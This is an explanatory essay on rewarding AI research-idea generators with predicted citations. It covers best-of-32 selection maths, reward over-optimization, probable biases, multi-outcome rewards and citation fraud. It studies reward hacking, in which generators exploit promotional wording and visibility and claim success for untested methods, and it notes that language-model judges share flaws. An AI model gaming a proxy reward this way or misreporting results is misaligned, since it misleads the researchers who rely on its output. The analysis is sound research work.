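Promotional wording is also associated with more citations. Marc Lerchenmueller, Olav Sorenson and Anupam Jena reported in 2019 that clinical papers with at least one of 25 positive words, such as "novel" or "unprecedented", in the title or abstract got about 9% more citations than comparable papers. In 2024 Hao Peng and colleagues found that grant applications with more promotional language were more likely to win funding, and that the resulting research had more citations.

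Neither result shows that the words caused the citations. Peng and colleagues also found that promotional applications tended to be more innovative, so some of the promotion was justified. But if "unprecedented" predicts citations in human papers, for whatever reason, a reward model can give a generated abstract a higher score for including it, and a generator can add the word to any idea. A human author who does this risks annoying a reviewer, but a generator is penalized only if the reward includes a penalty.

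### The gain from choosing the best of 32

How much these cues matter depends on how closely the reward tracks quality. The simplest case is a system like MIRAI, which writes 32 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose that the rewards and the quality of a generator's ideas both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If the correlation between them is r, then

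quality = r × reward + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise has nothing to do with the reward. The highest of 32 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The noise averages zero, so the expected quality of the chosen idea is 2.07 × r. The table shows the expected gain in quality for different values of r and different numbers of ideas.

| Correlation r | Best of 4 | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
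|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 2.07 | 3.24 |

The row for 0.57 uses the correlation between citations and expert grades in chemistry, the highest of the 34 subjects in the British assessment.

At r = 0.4, the average gain of 0.83 standard deviations would put the chosen idea above about 80% of the generator's output, which is a good result for a step that takes almost no computation. The chosen idea would still be worse than average nearly one time in five. At r = 0, its reward would be just as high, but it would be no better on average than an idea picked at random.

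The reward alone therefore doesn't show which row applies. A developer who sees scores rise by two standard deviations can't tell a gain of 1.18 from a gain of zero without asking experts to rate the ideas.

### Why the correlation may be lower for new ideas

The correlations between citations and expert grades were measured on published papers by thousands of teams. They could be weaker among one model's unpublished ideas, for several reasons.

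First, the ideas are probably more alike. A correlation shrinks when the items vary less in quality and the noise stays the same. If r is 0.4 among published papers, and one model's ideas vary only half as much in quality, r falls to

(0.4 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.4² + (0.4 × 0.5)²) = 0.21

The best of 32 ideas is then only 0.44 standard deviations better than the average idea, and that standard deviation is half as large as the one for published papers. Measured in standard deviations of published papers, the gain falls from 0.83 to 0.22.

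Second, the reward is only a prediction of citations. In a test on papers from early 2021, MIRAI's predictions correlated at about 0.62 with actual citations. If actual citations correlate at 0.4 with quality, and the predictions are related to quality only through citations, then the predictions correlate with quality at 0.62 × 0.4, or about 0.25. Picking the idea with the highest predicted citations out of 32 would gain about 0.5 standard deviations in quality on average.

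Third, published papers have results, which untested ideas lack. A clear and surprising result can impress expert graders and attract citations, which raises the correlation between grades and citations.

r could instead rise, because ideas for the same goal also differ less in topic and audience, which leaves less irrelevant variation to distort the reward model's scores. This would happen if differences in visibility shrank more than differences in quality. The experiment with 38 papers gives little reason to expect this, because the models ranked the papers badly once most differences in topic were gone. But that experiment measured citations, not quality, and nobody has measured r directly for a generator's ideas. Measuring it would require researchers to rate a few hundred of them without seeing the scores.

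### When visibility is easier to change than quality

Suppose an idea's reward is the sum of its quality and its visibility, and the two are unrelated. If the generator's ideas have a standard deviation of 1 in quality and 3 in visibility, their rewards have a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16, and a correlation with quality of 1/3.16, or 0.32.

Choosing the best of 32 raises the reward by 2.07 × 3.16, or about 6.5 points. Visibility and quality contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances, which are 9 and 1. About 5.9 of the 6.5 points come from visibility and 0.65 from quality, even though a point of either adds the same amount to the reward.

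The same rule applies to reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model, the method Tong and colleagues use. In this simple model, training shifts each part's average in proportion to that part's variance. Visibility therefore still accounts for 90% of the improvement, however long training lasts.

A language model's ideas probably vary more in presentation than in quality. A generator can name a system, mention a popular technology or switch from a small application to a larger one by changing a few words. To make a method sounder, it has to notice what is wrong with the method, which it may be unable to do. If so, reward won't help, because training can only reinforce good ideas that the generator already produces sometimes.

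Developers can change this balance by holding visibility fixed, as Kale and colleagues partly do by supplying a fixed research goal. If visibility's standard deviation fell from 3 to 1 in the example, half of the improvement would come from quality, and the gain in quality from the best of 32 would rise from 0.65 to 1.46. Removing irrelevant variation can therefore help as much as building a better predictor.

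### Over-optimization

In the model above, quality rises slowly but never falls. In real systems it can fall, because a generator trained to maximize predicted citations can produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the scores for such text may be meaningless.

In a classic 2022 experiment, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller ones. At first, the small and large models' scores both rose. With more optimization, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score peaked and fell.

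When they optimized by choosing the best of n outputs, the stand-in's score roughly followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. For a choice among n outputs, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The score peaks at d = α/(2β).

This helps answer whether 32 ideas are too many, which Li and Jacobson left open. For n = 32, d is about 1.58. If β is a fifth of α, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 ideas, so 32 is safe. If β is two fifths of α, the peak is at d = 1.25, or about 12 ideas, and choosing from 32 is worse than choosing from 12. Nobody has estimated α and β for a citation reward. Reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further than choosing from 32 ideas does, so it is more likely to pass the peak. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for straying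 from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

More recent work suggests that the problem is general. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models have problems already known from automatic metrics for text. Researchers once trained translation and summarization systems to maximize word overlap with a reference text, and the systems learned to produce the right words in sentences that were not fluent. Training with metrics that compared meaning instead of words greatly reduced this problem.

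Larger reward models and more data helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but they may not work as well for a citation reward. They narrow the gap between predicted and actual citations. A gap between actual citations and quality would remain, because even a perfect citation predictor would reward fame, timing and field size.

Nobody has tested the three citation-based systems for a peak of this kind. Their evaluations relied on language models, which can overlook the same flaws. In Gehrmann's test of whether summaries were faithful to their source, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The two models were probably using similar cues. A panel of such models could keep approving of a generator's ideas after human experts had stopped.

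### Likely preferences and aversions

The table lists what a generator trained on predicted citations would probably favor or avoid. "Observed" means the tendency appeared in the output of a system trained or steered by predicted citations. "Predictor" means it appeared in a model that predicts citations but not yet in a generator. "Inferred" means it follows from citation patterns.

| Tendency | Basis | Status |
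|---|---|---|
| Favors detailed methods with many named parts | Kale and colleagues' generator after reinforcement learning | Observed |
| Claims success for untested methods | One of five published sets of ideas from Kale and colleagues | Observed once |
| Favors topics with a large audience | MIRAI's selections, which GPT-5.4 rated as more significant but no newer or sounder | Observed |
| Favors surveys and reviews | McCoubrey and colleagues | Predictor |
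| Favors named, current technologies | McCoubrey and colleagues | Predictor |
| Favors broad appeal over rigor in a niche | Printed reasoning of Scientific Judge | Predictor |
| Avoids fields with few citations | MIRAI's 20 highest predictions, all about AI | Predictor |
| Favors reusable methods and tools | Lists of the most cited papers | Inferred |
| Favors promotional wording | Citations to human papers | Inferred |
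| Avoids replications | Citations rarely follow the evidence | Inferred |
| Avoids null results | Neglect of critical papers in the amyloid literature | Inferred |
| Avoids ideas that take years to catch on | Short citation windows | Inferred |

Even the observed tendencies may have other causes. For example, Kale and colleagues used no control generator, so the extra detail they found may be there only because language models tend to add detail in general.

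An aversion to replications is the most plausible of the inferred biases. A replication has no new method to name, and its abstract can't promise a surprise. Even when a replication overturns a famous result, later authors mostly keep citing the original. Systems that generate a new study from an existing paper could propose a replication, but a citation reward would not encourage it.

Scientific Thinker and MIRAI's generator invent the results in their abstracts, so if abstracts that report success score higher, a generator will never report a null result. Because the abstracts include results, a generator also can't propose to test whether X works and explain that a negative answer would be useful. Asking for a plan without results would fix this, provided that the reward model's training data also leave results out.

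Ideas that gain recognition slowly are the hardest case, because their citation labels are wrong until that recognition arrives. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which models forecast citations and awards, and they warn that such signals may underrepresent work that gains influence slowly or outside mainstream venues. Hull and Bihlo think an automatic filter based on predicted citations would surely have rejected Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability.

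Citation predictors also go out of date. Hull and Bihlo trained a small model on papers from before 2023, and the correlation between its predictions and actual citations fell from 0.71 at the start of 2023 to 0.51 when they included papers up to the spring of 2025. Part of the fall may be because the newest papers had little time to collect citations. Cao and colleagues found that computer science had the largest prediction errors of any field they tested and the largest rise in error on later papers. A generator trained on old labels would therefore keep proposing ideas that were fashionable when the labels were made, and in computer science those ideas could be out of date within a year or two.

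### The case for citation rewards

The reward can still be useful, because many of the tendencies in the table are good within limits. A reusable method saves other researchers work, and a paper that describes one often gets citations because people use the method. Predicted citations are therefore a reasonable reward for a developer who wants proposals for widely useful tools.

Aiming for a large audience is also reasonable, because the better of two equally sound ideas is usually the one that helps more people. Human scientists consider who will read their work when they choose projects, so a generator that does the same does not introduce a new bias.

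The alternatives also have faults. Expert ratings are expensive and inconsistent, language model judges share errors, and replication results are too scarce to train on. Citations at least come from people who didn't know anyone would train a model on them.

The strongest practical argument for training on predicted citations is that a generator only has to be useful alongside people. Researchers can discard bad proposals, and funders can pay for replications without a generator's help. Users who know the generator's weaknesses can correct for them.

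That argument works less well as more people use the same generator, and a citation reward that is reasonable for a single laboratory would be harmful if every laboratory used it. The citation predictor was trained on papers that appeared when few other groups had the same idea. If a thousand laboratories ask for ideas and receive variations on the same popular method, each paper will have far more rivals than the prediction accounts for. Neglecting replications and unfashionable questions would also do more harm, because fewer people would be left working on them.

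### Rewarding several outcomes at once

One possible improvement is to reward several kinds of impact, so that a generator can't do well by exploiting the quirks of one. In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seven outcomes to collect 215,928 pairs in which one item had clearly more impact than the other. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict which item in each pair had more impact.

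| Outcome | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| Awards | 68.0% | 83.7% |
| References in patents | 54.9% | 64.0% |
| News and social media | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Stars for code on GitHub | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Dataset downloads | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Model downloads | 54.1% | 64.4% |

A model trained on all seven outcomes together had an average accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 63.2% for separate models trained on one outcome each. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the outcomes provide complementary information. The improvement may also be partly because the combined model had several times as much training data.

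Awards look like the most promising addition because experts choose the winners, but the models' high accuracy at predicting them is misleading. The trained models were right 89.8% of the time on Nobel Prize papers and 74.8% on best-paper awards, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that language models may already have read about famous prizewinners. The test by Ye and colleagues is harder because models must predict the award tier of conference papers published after their evidence ends. The best of 11 models chose the right tier out of four only 33.6% of the time.

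Combining outcomes helps less when they share influences other than quality. Suppose each of seven rewards has a correlation of 0.4 with quality. If the other influences on the rewards are unrelated, the average of the seven has a correlation of about 0.76 with quality. Choosing the idea with the highest average out of 32 then raises expected quality by 1.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 when choosing by a single reward. If the other influences have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, and the gain is 1.03 standard deviations.

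The second case is closer to reality, because most of these outcomes depend on people noticing the work. Press coverage brings citations, famous authors attract both, and a popular topic helps with all of these outcomes. Adding media attention could make things worse, since psychology papers with more coverage seem less likely to replicate. Patents and downloads are more useful additions because they show that someone outside the usual circle of citers wanted to use the work.

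A better signal to combine with citations would be one that visibility can't easily raise, such as whether the code runs, whether the proposal's statistical analysis could detect the effect it predicts, or whether an expert finds a fatal flaw. Gehrmann notes that a diverse set of reward signals can reduce the problems of a single objective, and describes rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria.

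If developers average a soundness score with predicted citations, a popular topic can make up for a broken method. They can prevent this by counting predicted citations only for ideas that pass the soundness check. The generator may still learn to produce unsound ideas that pass the check, so a person should inspect some of the ideas that pass.

### Machine-written papers and bought citations

All of these rewards depend on citations keeping the meaning they had in the training data, which is doubtful if software starts to choose many references. Ye and colleagues cite research showing that language models reproduce existing citation patterns and sometimes exaggerate them, which could create a feedback loop.

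Suppose human authors would split 100 citations between two papers 55 to 45. The pairing rule of Tong and colleagues would exclude this pair because the lead is only 18% of the higher count. If software instead picks 30 of the 100 references and always chooses the better-known paper, the first paper gets 0.7 × 55 + 30, or 68.5 citations, and the second gets 31.5. The pair now passes the rule easily, and the judge learns to prefer the first paper, although no human opinion has changed.

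A generator could strengthen the loop by proposing ideas like those that were cited before. Researchers or AI systems would turn these ideas into papers, and writing assistants would fill in references to the same well-known work. The next reward model would then train on these citations and become more confident in the same preferences. Training only on citations made before AI writing tools became common would avoid this, but the labels would grow older every year. Another option is to collect labels that people must provide deliberately, such as statements of which earlier work a project depended on.

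In a 2024 study, Hazem Ibrahim, Yasir Zaki, Talal Rahwan and colleagues posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a commercial service. The citations then appeared on Google Scholar. Fifty is more than six times the 8-citation lead a pair of papers needs to enter Scientific Judge's training data, though the 30% rule would be harder to meet for highly cited papers.

A few bought citations would do little harm to a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs. If the buyers' papers had nothing in common, the citations would only add noise. Organized fraud is a bigger danger because companies that sell fake papers often reuse templates and topics. If those papers cite one another, a reward model can learn that the template brings citations. Li and Jacobson count only citations between arXiv papers, which excludes fraud in obscure journals but not in preprints.

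Citation rewards could also give honest authors a reason to change how they write. Hull and Bihlo warn of "citation hacking", in which authors adjust their style to score well on a predictor instead of improving the science, and Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about funding, hiring and promotion. If journals or funders started using the predictors that train idea generators, authors would learn to exploit them in the same ways as the generators. The next predictor would then be trained on the resulting papers, in which wording that used to indicate quality would show only that the author knew how the predictor worked.
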